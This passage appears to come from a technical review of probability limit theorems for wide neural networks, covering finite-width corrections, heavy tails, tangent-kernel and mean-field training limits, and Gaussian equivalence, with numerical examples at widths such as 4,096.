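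Krishnakumar Balasubramanian and Nathan Ross allow ReLU and other Lipschitz functions and bound W₁ for any finite set of inputs. Their rate worsens quickly with depth, because the last hidden layer contributes a term of order n^(−1/6) and the exponent shrinks by a factor of at least six for each earlier layer. Celli recovers the rate 1/√n at every depth with explicit constants, in Kolmogorov distance and W₁ for one input and in convex distance for several. However, the theorem for one input requires Gaussian biases and weights with a finite moment of order 5 × 2ᴸ⁺¹, which is the 20th moment for one hidden layer and the 10,240th for ten. Gaussian and bounded weights satisfy this moment condition at every depth.

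### Whole functions

Functional theorems compare the network with the Gaussian process as whole random functions, usually by their largest difference over a set of inputs. Theorems about a finite list of inputs, by contrast, do not limit what the network does between those inputs. Functional convergence has long been known without a rate. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (Bassetti and De Palma, 2026) proves it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. The theorem requires the last layer's weights to have more finite moments than the input has values, so more than 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image. For a finite list of images, slightly more than two moments are enough.

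Convergence rates for whole functions have been hard to obtain, and several of the earlier results restrict the inputs to a sphere. One of these results, for Lipschitz functions and d input coordinates, has a rate of about n^(−1/(8d−2)) with one hidden layer. At d = 10 and width n = 4,096, this factor is 0.90, so the width reduces the bound by only about 10%. Favaro and colleagues allow a full ball of inputs and any depth, and obtain a rate of n^(−1/8) for smooth g.

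In *Lifting finite-sample Gaussian approximation of wide neural networks to functional convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove a rate of n^(−1/2) on any closed and bounded set of inputs, for one hidden layer and a polynomial activation g. They apply the bound of Basteri and Trevisan to a grid of inputs, measure the error per input, and refine the grid until it fills the set. The constant stays bounded because a polynomial of fixed degree has finitely many coefficients, which bounds the rank of the kernel matrix however fine the grid is. For ReLU the rank grows as the grid gets finer, so this proof fails.

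The table summarises the results. "Not explicit" means that a theorem proves that a constant exists but does not give its value.

| Result | Assumptions | Distance | Rate in width n | Effect of depth L | Effect of k inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Gaussian weights, Lipschitz g | W₂ | n^(−1/2) | exponential | depends on the kernel's smallest positive eigenvalue |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian weights | total variation and W₁ for one input; convex for several | n^(−1) for one input; n^(−1/2) for several | not explicit | not explicit |
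| Trevisan | Gaussian weights, Lipschitz g, invertible kernels | every Wₚ | n^(−1) | not explicit | not explicit |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian weights, invertible kernels | total variation, W₂ | n^(−1) | not explicit | not explicit |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | general weights, Lipschitz g | W₁ | n^(−1/6) for L = 1 | exponent shrinks at least sixfold per layer | not explicit |
| Celli | general weights with high moments, Lipschitz g | Kolmogorov and W₁ for one input; convex for several | n^(−1/2) | explicit, 2 to a power of order L³ | explicit, includes a factor k^(k+6) |
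| Giovagnini and colleagues | general weights, smooth bounded g | total variation, W₁ | n^(−1/2) | not explicit | one input only |
| Agazzi and colleagues | Tensor Programs, Gaussian weights, Lipschitz g | every Wₚ | n^(−1/2) | not explicit | not explicit |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | Gaussian weights, polynomial g | W₂ of the largest error over all inputs | n^(−1/2) | one hidden layer only | none |

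### The explicit bounds at width 4,096

Wiederhold and colleagues write out the constant in Basteri and Trevisan's bound for one hidden layer. For one input, ReLU, and pre-activations and outputs of variance 1, the constant is √5. At width 4,096, which is common in language models, the bound on W₂ is therefore √5/64, or about 0.035. This is well below √2, so the bound is informative, but it is loose. The leading correction to the Gaussian shape, from the fourth cumulant, gives an estimate of about 0.0004 for the true distance.

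A second input can make the bound useless. If the pre-activations at two inputs have correlation 0.999, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is about 0.001 and the bound rises to 2.2, although the distance between two pairs of outputs with these variances is never more than 2. The two outputs are almost equal, so the true distance should be only about √2 times the distance for one input. The bound is too large because the proof divides by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue.

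Depth causes a similar problem. In the deep version of the bound, as Celli presents it, each layer multiplies the error from earlier layers by √C_W times the largest slope of g. With ReLU and C_W = 2, this factor is √2. Even with every other constant set to one, the total bound passes √2 at 11 hidden layers and reaches about 2,500 at 32.

The bounds for general weights are weaker still. For three hidden layers, the terms in Balasubramanian and Ross's bound are at least 0.25, 0.79 and 0.96, so their sum is at least 2.0 before it is multiplied by an unknown constant. Celli's bound for one hidden layer and one input exceeds 10²¹, leaving out a factor that depends on the network's moments. If that factor is at least 1, the bound drops below 1 only at widths above 10⁴⁶.

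Celli uses the explicit constants mainly to study networks whose depth grows with their width. The distance tends to zero if L stays below the cube root of half the base-2 logarithm of n. At n = 4,096 this threshold is 1.8, which permits one hidden layer. Two hidden layers need a width above 65,536. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, a more careful version of the argument gives an error of order √(L/n), which is 0.09 for 32 layers of width 4,096, before multiplying by the constant. The numbers in the general theorem are therefore huge because it covers every Lipschitz function and weight distribution, and random networks of ordinary size may be very close to Gaussian.

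For whole functions, the constant of Wiederhold and colleagues contains the factor (r + 1)ᵈ, where r is the degree of the polynomial g and d is the number of input coordinates. For r = 2 and d = 10, dividing this factor by 64 gives about 920.

### Which moments a distance controls

W₁ equals the largest difference between two distributions' averages of the same function, over all functions whose slope is at most 1. It therefore bounds the differences in mean and in average absolute value. The square of the output has unbounded slope, so W₁ gives no bound on the difference in second moments. W₂ does, because the root-mean-square values of two distributions differ by at most their W₂ distance. In general, Wₚ bounds differences in moments up to order p, but not in higher moments.

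In the one-layer example, W₂ is below 0.035, so the second moment must lie between 0.93 and 1.07. The theorem adds nothing here, because a direct calculation shows that the mean is exactly 0 and the variance exactly 1 at every width. We would like to bound the higher moments, but a bound on W₂ does not bound them. For example, moving a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ from a standard Gaussian out to ±100 gives a distribution within 0.035 of the original in W₂, but raises the fourth moment from 3 to 15.

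The theorems of Trevisan and of Agazzi and colleagues hold for every p, so each fixed moment converges to its Gaussian value. The constants depend on p and their values are not stated, so the theorems give no numerical bound on, say, the 36th moment at a given width.

A small total variation distance between two distributions does not bound the difference between their moments when the quantity is unbounded. Moving a probability mass of one in a million changes the distance by at most one in a million, but moving it a million units to the right shifts the mean by 1. Total variation does bound the difference in the probability of any event, but this error is additive. If the distance were 1/4,096, an event with a probability of one in a billion under the Gaussian could have a probability of up to about 0.00024 in the network. Guarantees about rare failures therefore need much finer control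 than any of these theorems provide.

### A fresh draw, not a given network

The bound of Basteri and Trevisan shows that, over the random draw of the weights, the output of a one-layer ReLU network of width 4,096 at a chosen input has a nearly Gaussian distribution. The bound no longer applies once the weights are fixed, because the output is then a single number.

Functional theorems also cover the average of a network's output over a bounded set of inputs, because this average depends on the whole function. In the limit, the average is Gaussian across networks with mean zero, and its variance follows from the kernel by the earlier rule for pairs of independent inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, so that two random inputs are nearly perpendicular. For ReLU with C_b = 0, C_W = 2 and three hidden layers, the correlation of 0.60 found above then gives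 the average output a standard deviation about 0.78 times that of the output at a single input. As with Jonasson's sign networks, most of these networks have a mean output well away from zero, and finding the mean for a particular network requires its weights.

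## Corrections for finite width and growing depth

At finite width, the output of a random network with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian whose variance A is random. Each layer adds a small fluctuation to A, and these accumulate, so the output's distance from a Gaussian depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width, L/n.

### A ReLU network, one layer at a time

Take L hidden ReLU layers of width n with no biases and weights of variance 2/n. Let S be the squared length of one layer's activation vector. Given that vector, the next layer's pre-activations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2S/n. The squared length of the next activation vector is therefore S times the factor

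X = (2/n) Σ max(gⱼ, 0)², summed over the n neurons,

where the gⱼ are independent standard normals. Each term max(g, 0)² has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2, so its variance is 5/4. It follows that X has mean 1 and variance (4/n²) × n × 5/4 = 5/n. The distribution of X does not depend on the earlier layers, so the L factors are independent and their second moments multiply. After L layers, the squared length divided by its mean has second moment (1 + 5/n)ᴸ.

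At n = 256 and L = 32, (1 + 5/n)ᴸ is about 1.86. The kurtosis of a variable with mean zero is its fourth moment divided by its squared variance, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. The pre-activation after the last hidden layer is √A times an independent standard normal, so its kurtosis is 3(1 + 5/n)ᴸ, or about 5.6 at this width and depth. Its variance equals the infinite-width value exactly at every width and depth, so checking the variance alone would not reveal the difference in kurtosis.

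In this example, the squared pre-activations of two neurons in the same layer have a correlation of about 0.19 because the neurons share A.

Much of the effect comes from multiplying random matrices and would remain without the ReLU. In a linear network with weights of variance 1/n, the factor at each layer has variance 2/n, and the kurtosis at the same width and depth is still about 3.85.

If the layers differ in width, the sum of 1/n over the layers replaces L/n, as *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022) notes for networks whose layers are all wide. A single bottleneck layer of width 16 adds as much to this sum as 16 layers of width 256.

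### Hanin's hierarchy of cumulants

The ReLU calculation works because only the length of the activation vector matters. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2024) proves a more general result that covers other non-linear functions. It assumes Gaussian weights and biases, hidden widths proportional to n, and a non-linear function that grows no faster than a polynomial. Functions with kinks, such as ReLU, also require a non-degenerate limiting covariance. All odd cumulants of the pre-activations are zero, and as n grows with the depth fixed, a cumulant of even order k is at most of order n^(1−k/2). The fourth cumulant therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, the sixth as 1/n² and the eighth as 1/n³.

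To leading order, the cumulants of order k in one layer depend only on cumulants of order k and below in the previous layer. This makes the system a hierarchy that one can solve from the bottom up. The first step concerns V, the variance of A, which is one third of the fourth cumulant:

V⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾ = T/n + χ² V⁽ℓ⁾ + an error of order 1/n².

The term T/n is the fluctuation added because the layer averages over only n neurons. The factor χ is the derivative of the next layer's variance with respect to this layer's variance, in the infinite-width limit. If χ stayed above 1, fluctuations would grow exponentially with depth. Researchers therefore choose the weight and bias variances so that χ is close to 1 in deep layers, which they call tuning to criticality.

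For ReLU with C_W = 2 and no biases, χ is exactly 1 and T is 5K², where K is the infinite-width variance. V/K² then grows by 5/n per layer and reaches 5L/n. For the hyperbolic tangent, the critical choice is C_W = 1 without biases. K then shrinks like 1/(2L), and V/K² approaches 2L/(3n). To this order, the kurtosis is 3 + 15L/n for ReLU and 3 + 2L/n for the hyperbolic tangent, or 4.9 and 3.25 in the example. So a deep random network with hyperbolic tangents is much closer to Gaussian than a ReLU network of the same shape.

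Hanin also solves the recursions for the sixth and eighth cumulants. Divided by the matching power of the variance, they grow like (L/n)² and (L/n)³, so Hanin calls L/n the effective depth of the network.

The leading terms can still be inaccurate at ordinary sizes. In the ReLU example they give a kurtosis of 4.9 instead of 5.6, and for variance 1 they give a sixth cumulant of about 18 instead of 41. The expansion is in powers of 5L/n, which is 0.625 here even though L/n is only 1/8.

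A related theorem covers the average of any continuous function f that grows no faster than a polynomial. For a single pre-activation z,

E[f(z)] = ⟨f⟩ + (V/8) ⟨f⁗⟩ + an error of order 1/n²,

where ⟨·⟩ is an average over a Gaussian with the same variance as z, and f⁗ is the fourth derivative. To derive this, first hold A fixed, so that z is Gaussian. The average of f then changes with A at a rate of half the average second derivative. Expanding around the mean of A removes the first-order term, and the second-order term gives V/8. Further terms reduce the error to any chosen power of 1/n.

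### Theorems and expansions without error bounds

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* contains many of these ideas in an earlier form. Hanin, one of its three authors, describes its derivations as having a physics level of rigor. The derivations compute the leading terms in 1/n without proving a bound on the remaining terms. Sho Yaida had derived the recursion for the fourth cumulant in the same style in 2020. Hanin's 2024 paper proves some of these results and extends them to higher cumulants, but only for networks before training.

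| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The fourth cumulant is of order 1/n and follows a layer-by-layer recursion | Physics-style derivation by Yaida, later a theorem by Hanin |
| Every cumulant of even order k is at most of order n^(1−k/2) | Theorem by Hanin, at fixed depth |
| The normalized sixth and eighth cumulants grow like (L/n)² and (L/n)³ | Theorem by Hanin for ReLU, hyperbolic tangent and similar functions |
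| The output has a limiting distribution whenever L/n tends to a constant | Theorem for ReLU-like functions at one input; conjecture for other critical networks |
| Formulas for the output of a network after training, to first order in 1/n | Expansion without an error bound |

The theorems do not give a numerical error bound for a network of a particular size, because their constants have no stated values. These constants depend on the inputs, the non-linear function and the layer. In the result for the growth with L/n, the constant in the remainder may grow with L, so a small 1/n alone does not justify dropping the remainder in a deep network.

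### Depth proportional to width

For ReLU, we can describe the whole distribution of the squared length when depth and width grow together. The logarithm of the squared length is a sum of L independent terms, each with mean about −5/(2n) and variance about 5/n. By the central limit theorem, this sum is approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5L/n, so the squared length is approximately log-normal.

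Hanin and Nica prove this limit in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They also allow non-Gaussian weights if the distribution is symmetric, has finite moments of every order and gives no single value positive probability. The shape of the weight distribution then affects β only through a small term from the first layer. The k-th moment of the normalized squared length is approximately exp(k(k − 1)β/2). In the example, this gives 1.87 for the second moment and 6.5 for the third; the exact values are 1.86 and 6.3.

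The mean of a log-normal variable can be far from its typical value. In the example, the median squared length is about 0.73 of the mean. At L = n = 256, this ratio is about 0.08, and the kurtosis of the next pre-activation is about 424. Most such networks shrink their input strongly, while rare draws with very large outputs keep the mean unchanged.

The order of the limits also matters. The normalized squared length becomes constant if n goes to infinity first, but tends to zero in almost every network if n stays fixed while L grows, even though its mean remains 1.

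The log-normal factor makes very large outputs much more likely. At n = 256 and L = 32, the limiting formula gives a probability of about one in 4,000 that the output is more than six standard deviations from zero, compared with two in a billion for a Gaussian. Hanin and Nica's error bound is too loose to guarantee this probability. For the distribution function of the log-length, the bound is of order (Σ 1/n²)^(1/5), which here is 0.22 before multiplying by an unknown constant.

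*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact output density at any finite width. The density is a sum of special functions, with one term for each combination of how many neurons are active in each hidden layer. In the example, the sum would have 256³², or about 10⁷⁷, terms. The formula also includes the probability that every neuron in at least one hidden layer is off, which makes the output exactly zero. This probability is negligible at width 256 but about 87% for 32 layers of width 4.

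Noci and colleagues also prove that, with depth proportional to width, the output's moments converge to those of a Gaussian multiplied by an independent log-normal variable. A log-normal distribution shares all its moments with other distributions, and so does this product. Convergence of all the moments therefore does not establish the limiting distribution here, although it usually would. Proving convergence in distribution requires comparing the distributions directly, as Hanin and Nica do.

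Residual connections reduce the effect. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, study layers that add α times the previous pre-activations to λ times the usual ReLU branch. With α = λ, β grows by 2.25/n per layer instead of 5/n, and the kurtosis in the example falls to about 4.0. This calculation holds for "balanced" networks, where each neuron keeps either positive or negative values, chosen at random.

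In ordinary residual networks, slightly fewer than half the neurons are active on average and the activity of different layers is correlated. Li and colleagues prove a log-normal limit for these networks only under the unproved conjecture that the direction of each layer's vector is close to uniformly distributed. Their simulations at width 100 support the conjecture, and the results differ clearly from the Gaussian prediction even at a depth-to-width ratio of 0.1.

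If L/n tends to zero instead, the Gaussian limit can still hold as depth grows. Celli's general theorem allows depth to grow only very slowly. For a single input, bounded Lipschitz functions, and suitable weight and bias variances, however, Celli obtains an error of order L/n, even with non-Gaussian weights.

ReLU networks pose a further difficulty with several inputs, because their outputs for different inputs become highly correlated as depth grows. In the infinite-width limit, the correlation for two perpendicular inputs of equal length is about 0.97 after 32 layers and tends to 1 as more layers are added. Hanin suggests that a useful joint limit for the whole function would require rescaling the distances between inputs, but leaves this open. None of these joint-limit theorems covers attention layers.

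### Heavier tails in each layer

At every finite width, the tails of the pre-activation distribution get heavier with depth. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* for Gaussian weights and activation functions that, like ReLU, grow linearly in at least one direction. Up to constants, the probability that a pre-activation in layer ℓ exceeds x in size falls like exp(−x^(2/ℓ)). The first layer is Gaussian, the second has exponential tails, and in the 32nd the exponent of x is 1/16.

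A product of independent Gaussians shows why. For a product of ℓ of them to be as large as x, each needs to be only about x^(1/ℓ) in size. The probability that all ℓ are this large is roughly exp(−ℓx^(2/ℓ)/2), much larger than the probability that a single Gaussian is as large as x.

These tails do not prevent each fixed moment from converging as the width goes to infinity. At any fixed width, however, sufficiently high moments are much larger than a Gaussian's, because the k-th root of the k-th moment grows like k^(ℓ/2) instead of √k. After 32 hidden layers of width 256, the output's 36th moment is more than 10³⁶ times that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Chebyshev-type bounds that assume Gaussian-sized high moments therefore do not apply to such an ensemble.

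Bounded activation functions avoid this problem. With tanh, for example, activations cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, so A is bounded and the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's at any depth, up to a change of scale.

### When more cumulants make the estimate worse

One might hope to correct for non-Gaussian shape by including more and more cumulants. For deep ReLU networks this eventually fails, even for a smooth and bounded function. Scale the output z of the example network to variance 1 and estimate the average of cos z over the random weights. For a given A this average is exp(−A/2), so expanding around A = 1 gives

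E[cos z] = e^(−1/2) Σ (−1/2)^q E[(A − 1)^q] / q!, summed over q ≥ 0.

This is the Hermite series from the closure problem, applied to the cosine. Its term with index q uses moments of z up to order 2q. The exact average is about 0.653.

| Highest moment of z used | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.607 | −0.047 |
| 4 | 0.672 | +0.018 |
| 6 | 0.637 | −0.016 |
| 8 | 0.671 | +0.018 |
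| 10 | 0.627 | −0.026 |
| 12 | 0.707 | +0.054 |
| 14 | 0.497 | −0.156 |

The first correction removes more than half of the error, but from the tenth moment on the estimates get steadily worse. By the result of Vladimirova and colleagues, moments of order k in layer ℓ grow like k^(kℓ/2). The terms of the series divide these moments by something comparable to k!, which grows roughly like kᵏ. From the third layer on, the moments therefore grow faster than the factorials, and the series diverges however wide the network is.

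Such a series can still be asymptotic, meaning that the error after any fixed number of terms shrinks at a known rate as the width grows. Hanin's expansion theorem has this form. The same paper's informal overview of the proof treats the infinite series as convergent, which cannot be true for ReLU networks beyond the second layer. With hyperbolic tangents, the series for the cosine does converge because A is bounded.

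At greater widths, the corrections start growing much later in the series. For 32 layers of width 4,096, the first correction to the average of cos z is about 0.003 and the second about 0.00006, so a few terms are enough for most purposes. The usual rule is to stop near the smallest term.

The heavy tails that cause this divergence come from averaging over the weights. For a fixed ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, the output grows at most linearly with the size of the input, so its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's at any depth, up to scale. A cumulant series for that network may still diverge or converge slowly for other reasons, but the heavy tails of the random ensemble do not determine whether it converges.

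## Limit theorems for networks after training

The theorems about wide random networks assume that the weights are independent. Gradient descent makes them dependent, because the update to each weight depends on the current values of all the others. Theorems about trained networks therefore need a substitute for independence. Researchers have found one for cases where training barely changes the hidden neurons, where neurons affect each other only through an average over all of them, and where training adjusts only the last layer.

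### The neural tangent kernel

The network f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ g(wᵢ·x/√n₀) has one hidden layer of width n, and its weights all start as independent standard Gaussians. The derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is of order 1/√n, so gradient descent on a fixed training set moves each weight by only about 1/√n. Together, the changes across all n hidden units move the output by an amount of order one. Each hidden pre-activation changes by about 1/√n, which is 0.016 at width 4,096.

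Over such short distances the output is almost a linear function of the weights. If we replace the network with its tangent at the starting weights, training depends only on the neural tangent kernel k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), where the gradients are with respect to the weights. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced this kernel in 2018 and proved that it tends to a fixed function as the width grows. With squared loss, training for a time t then gives

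fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − k(x, X) k⁻¹ (1 − e^(−kt)) (f₀(X) − y),

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their targets, and k on its own for the matrix of kernel values on X. The trained output is an affine function of the initial outputs. Those are Gaussian in the limit, so the trained output is Gaussian too.

Suppose there is one training example with target y, and g is the probit function 2Φ(x) − 1. After long training, the output at the example equals y for every initialization. If the example and a second input both have squared length n₀ and their inner product is n₀/2, the output at the second input has mean 0 and variance 0.333 before training, and mean 0.46y and variance 0.256 after long training. These means and variances are taken over random initializations, not over inputs.

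The finite-width error was unknown until recently. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, prove that at a fixed training time t and a single test input, the output's squared W₂ distance from the Gaussian is at most of order (log n)/n. The bound also has a term that grows like t⁸, but this term has a higher power of 1/n, so the bound still tends to zero if t grows as a small enough power of n. The factor t⁸ comes from rare initializations for which the proof has no lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, and it may not be sharp. At initialization the squared distance shrinks like 1/n², which suggests that the (log n)/n term is not sharp either. Mosig García and colleagues also trained 10,000 networks on a single example at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the measured distance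 fell roughly as a power of the width.

The theorem covers one hidden layer and bounded, smooth functions g, which excludes ReLU. For N training inputs of squared length n₀, targets of ±1 and the probit function, its condition requires the width n to exceed about 38N³ log n, so a thousand examples would need a width above 10¹². The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments worked at far smaller widths, which the theorem does not cover.

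A similar result holds without gradient descent. Bayesian inference starts from the distribution of random networks and reweights each one by its likelihood, which measures how well the network fits the data. Celli and Peccati prove that, for a bounded and continuous likelihood, the total variation distance between the reweighted outputs and the reweighted Gaussian process is at most of order 1/n. The constant can be enormous because reweighting can multiply the distance by roughly the ratio of the largest likelihood to the average likelihood over random networks. This ratio usually grows exponentially with the number of examples.

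The main limitation of the kernel approach is that the network learns no features. Its hidden layer is almost as random after training as before, and training changes only how its features are combined. Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved that this is unavoidable in the infinite-width limit under the standard scaling of weights and learning rates. A billion-parameter language model violates nearly all of the approach's assumptions. It has many layers with attention, is trained with cross-entropy instead of squared loss on far more examples than it has neurons in a layer, and depends on features learned in training.

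### Neurons as draws from a learned distribution

Dividing the output by n instead of √n, and raising the learning rate to match, lets the hidden neurons move by an amount of order one. The network is then f(x) = (1/n) Σ g(wᵢ·x), and gradient descent moves each neuron according to

dwᵢ/dt = E[(y − f(x)) g′(wᵢ·x) x],

where the average is over the data. The other neurons enter this equation only through f(x), which is an average over all of them. In an infinitely wide network, the law of large numbers makes this average deterministic. Each neuron then moves without regard to any other particular neuron, and neurons that start independent stay independent. They all follow one probability law, which changes during training and is generally not Gaussian. Researchers call this the mean-field limit, and the persistence of independence "propagation of chaos".

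Unlike the tangent-kernel theorems, a mean-field theorem gives information about the individual trained network. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) measures the error by the mean squared difference, over the inputs, between the finite network and the limit. Like a W₂ distance, the square root of this error bounds the differences between the two in mean and root-mean-square output. The paper's bound on the error holds for most draws of the starting weights, so wide networks trained this way avoid the large differences that Jonasson found between networks with random weights. One still has to compute the limiting function, which usually has no closed formula. Researchers often approximate it by training a very wide network.

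At the start of training, the squared error is of order 1/n, as for any average of n independent draws. Training can amplify it. The standard argument, based on Grönwall's inequality, gives a bound of the form

squared error ≤ e^(at) × poly(d)/n,

where a limits how fast the gradient can change, d is the number of input coordinates and poly(d) is some polynomial in d. With a = 1 and n = 4,096, this bound exceeds 1 after t ≈ 8.3 even without the polynomial factor, and a tenfold increase in width buys only 2.3 more units of time. Many problems need much longer. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) criticizes most earlier results for not controlling the error at a finite width over such periods.

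Adding random noise to every update helps because it makes the effect of old errors fade. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026), a preprint, claims a squared Wasserstein error of order 1/n at all times for two-layer networks trained with noise. But according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), convergence slows as the noise decreases, and the existing theorems do not make this dependence explicit. The same review mentions a bound for training without noise that grows only polynomially in time, but it requires a kind of local convexity that neural networks may not have.

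Glasgow and Bruna assume neither noise nor convexity, and follow the gap between each neuron and its partner in the infinite-width system. The term that can amplify this gap is an average of the prediction error times g″, so its size is at most a constant times √Rₜ, where Rₜ is the loss in excess of the best possible. The total amplification is therefore at most exponential in the integral of √Rₜ over time. If Rₜ falls faster than 1/t², the integral is finite and the error stays bounded for all time. For Rₜ of order t^(−c), the squared error is at most poly(d) × n^(−min(1, c/6)), provided the integral grows no faster than log d. The rate in n is n^(−1/2) at c = 3 and the ideal 1/n for c ≥ 6.

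Glasgow and Bruna extend the bound to a finite number of training samples and a finite step size. The theorem still covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that the loss decays in the infinite-width system. They checked this assumption on synthetic problems, where it often held if the target was smooth enough.

### Deeper networks

*Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks* extends the analysis to several layers. Over any fixed training time, the deviation due to sampling finitely many neurons is Gaussian at scale 1/√n, where n is the width, and its covariance follows from the limiting law. A trained network's output is then a deterministic function plus a small Gaussian term, whose randomness again comes from the starting weights. The moments of the rescaled deviation provably converge at rate n^(−1/8), which is still 0.35 at width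 4,096. Under some conditions, the variance of the output deviation, rescaled by the width, goes to zero after long training.

In a residual network, depth can partly substitute for width, because every layer adds to a running sum, which therefore averages over the neurons of all layers together. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) proves an error bound of order 1/L + √(D/(LM)) for a network with L layers, M hidden neurons per layer and a running sum of D coordinates. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had L = 96, M = 49,152 and D = 12,288, which would give 0.010 + 0.051. This estimate omits an unstated constant and ignores GPT-3's attention layers. The bound also holds only after a fixed number of gradient steps, whereas GPT-3 trained for roughly 94,000.

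For general architectures, Yang and Hu worked out how the initialization and learning rate of each layer must scale with width so that every layer learns features as fast as possible without instability. They call this the maximal-update parametrization. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compares it with alternatives on three-layer networks. Features stayed near their starting values under standard scaling, moved but became too similar under another scheme, and moved while staying diverse under the maximal-update parametrization. The infinite-width limit treats a fixed number of training steps as one Tensor Program. In this limit, the histories of different neurons' pre-activations in each layer are independent draws from a common distribution that the program determines.

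Dynamical mean-field theory describes the same kind of limit through equations for how a typical neuron's pre-activations correlate across training steps and examples. The correlations determine the distribution of the neuron's history, which determines the correlations, so one solves the equations by iteration. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the equations for deep networks in 2022, using methods from physics that give no error bound at a particular width.

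Using the maximal-update scaling in a large language model is not enough for the theorems to apply. Most of them keep the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, but GPT-3 took more than seven steps per unit of width. The condition on the loss also seems unattainable. In the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022, the part of the excess loss that depends on training data falls like the number of tokens to the power −0.28, far slower than 1/t². Some recent theorems prove propagation of chaos in deep transformers, but their independent particles are the tokens in the context, not the neurons. Trained language models also have outlier activations in only a handful of coordinates. This fits badly with theorems in which all neurons follow one law, because outliers should then make up a roughly constant fraction of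 the layer as it widens.

### Replacing features with Gaussians

If training adjusts only the output weights θ and leaves the hidden weights W at their random initial values, the prediction is θ·g(Wx), a weighted sum of features g(Wx) that are fixed functions of the input x. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that replacing these features with jointly Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance does not change the training or test error in the limit. The randomness in the prediction comes from the inputs, so such a result describes the output distribution of one trained network.

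For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite expansion splits each feature into a constant, a linear part and a non-linear remainder. For ReLU and weight vectors wᵢ of length 1, the replacement would be

0.399 + 0.5 wᵢ·x + 0.301 ξᵢ,

where the ξᵢ are standard Gaussians independent of x and of each other. The theorem, which Hu and Lu and separately Montanari and Saeed proved in 2022, applies when the number of samples N, the number of features n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. The target may depend on x only through a few linear projections. Both proofs assume features with mean zero, so they do not cover ReLU as it stands.

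The theorem holds even though single features are far from Gaussian, because θ spreads over many of them, which makes their weighted sum nearly Gaussian. It also holds because a quadratic function of the input has about d²/2 coefficients, which N samples cannot determine if N is proportional to d. The non-linear part of the features therefore acts as noise, and the network learns only a linear function of x.

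### Two ways to break the equivalence

One gradient step on the hidden weights can be enough to break Gaussian equivalence. The step adds approximately the same vector v to every neuron's weights, in different amounts aᵢ, so the pre-activations become wᵢ·x + aᵢ v·x. If the step is small, the shared term aᵢ v·x is negligible in each neuron. A large step makes it comparable to wᵢ·x, and the average over many neurons then contains a non-linear function of v·x. Increasing the width does not remove this function, just as it did not remove the skewness caused by a shared source in a single layer. Jimmy Ba and colleagues proved in 2022 that Gaussian equivalence still holds after a small first step, so the trained features cannot outperform the best linear predictor. After a sufficiently large step, they can outperform it for certain targets.

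More data has a similar effect even with frozen hidden weights. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, let the numbers of samples and features grow like d². The network can now learn quadratic functions. If the target depends on a single direction u, the prediction behaves like

α(G² − 1)/√2 + βH,

where G = u·x and H are independent standard Gaussians. The squared term remains however large d becomes. Suppose it contributes half of the variance. The prediction then exceeds its mean by four standard deviations about once in 270 inputs, compared with once in 31,600 for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If the target is instead a quadratic form with many small eigenvalues, no single square dominates and the prediction is nearly Gaussian.

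Wen and colleagues show the failure in simulations with d = 50, N = 1,250 and ReLU features. They chose two targets for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions: a function of a single direction and a random polynomial. The model predicted the test error correctly for the random polynomial with every combination of losses they tried, but for the single-direction target only when both the training loss and the test loss were quadratic. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model matches by design, so predicting it correctly is not evidence that the outputs are Gaussian.

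To fix this, Wen and colleagues use a conditional Gaussian model, which keeps the projections of x that the target depends on, together with their squares and products, and replaces only the rest with Gaussians. For s directions, this adds s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian terms. They prove that the model gives the right training error to within order d^(−c), for some unspecified c > 0, and the right test error in the limit. In simulations, it also correctly located the point at which the network can classify all its training data without error, which the purely Gaussian model failed to do.

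The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a convex loss, some regularization and a polynomial g whose linear coefficient shrinks as d grows. The test error result also requires stronger convexity and a technical condition that must be checked for each problem. Neither the original theorem nor the corrected one applies to a language model, which takes text as input and trains all its layers with a non-quadratic loss over many gradient steps. Gaussian equivalence has nevertheless predicted errors accurately in many simulations with real data and with features from trained networks, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. For such networks it gives only an estimate, and accurate predictions of average error do not show that it is accurate for rare outputs.

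## Measured activations of trained language models

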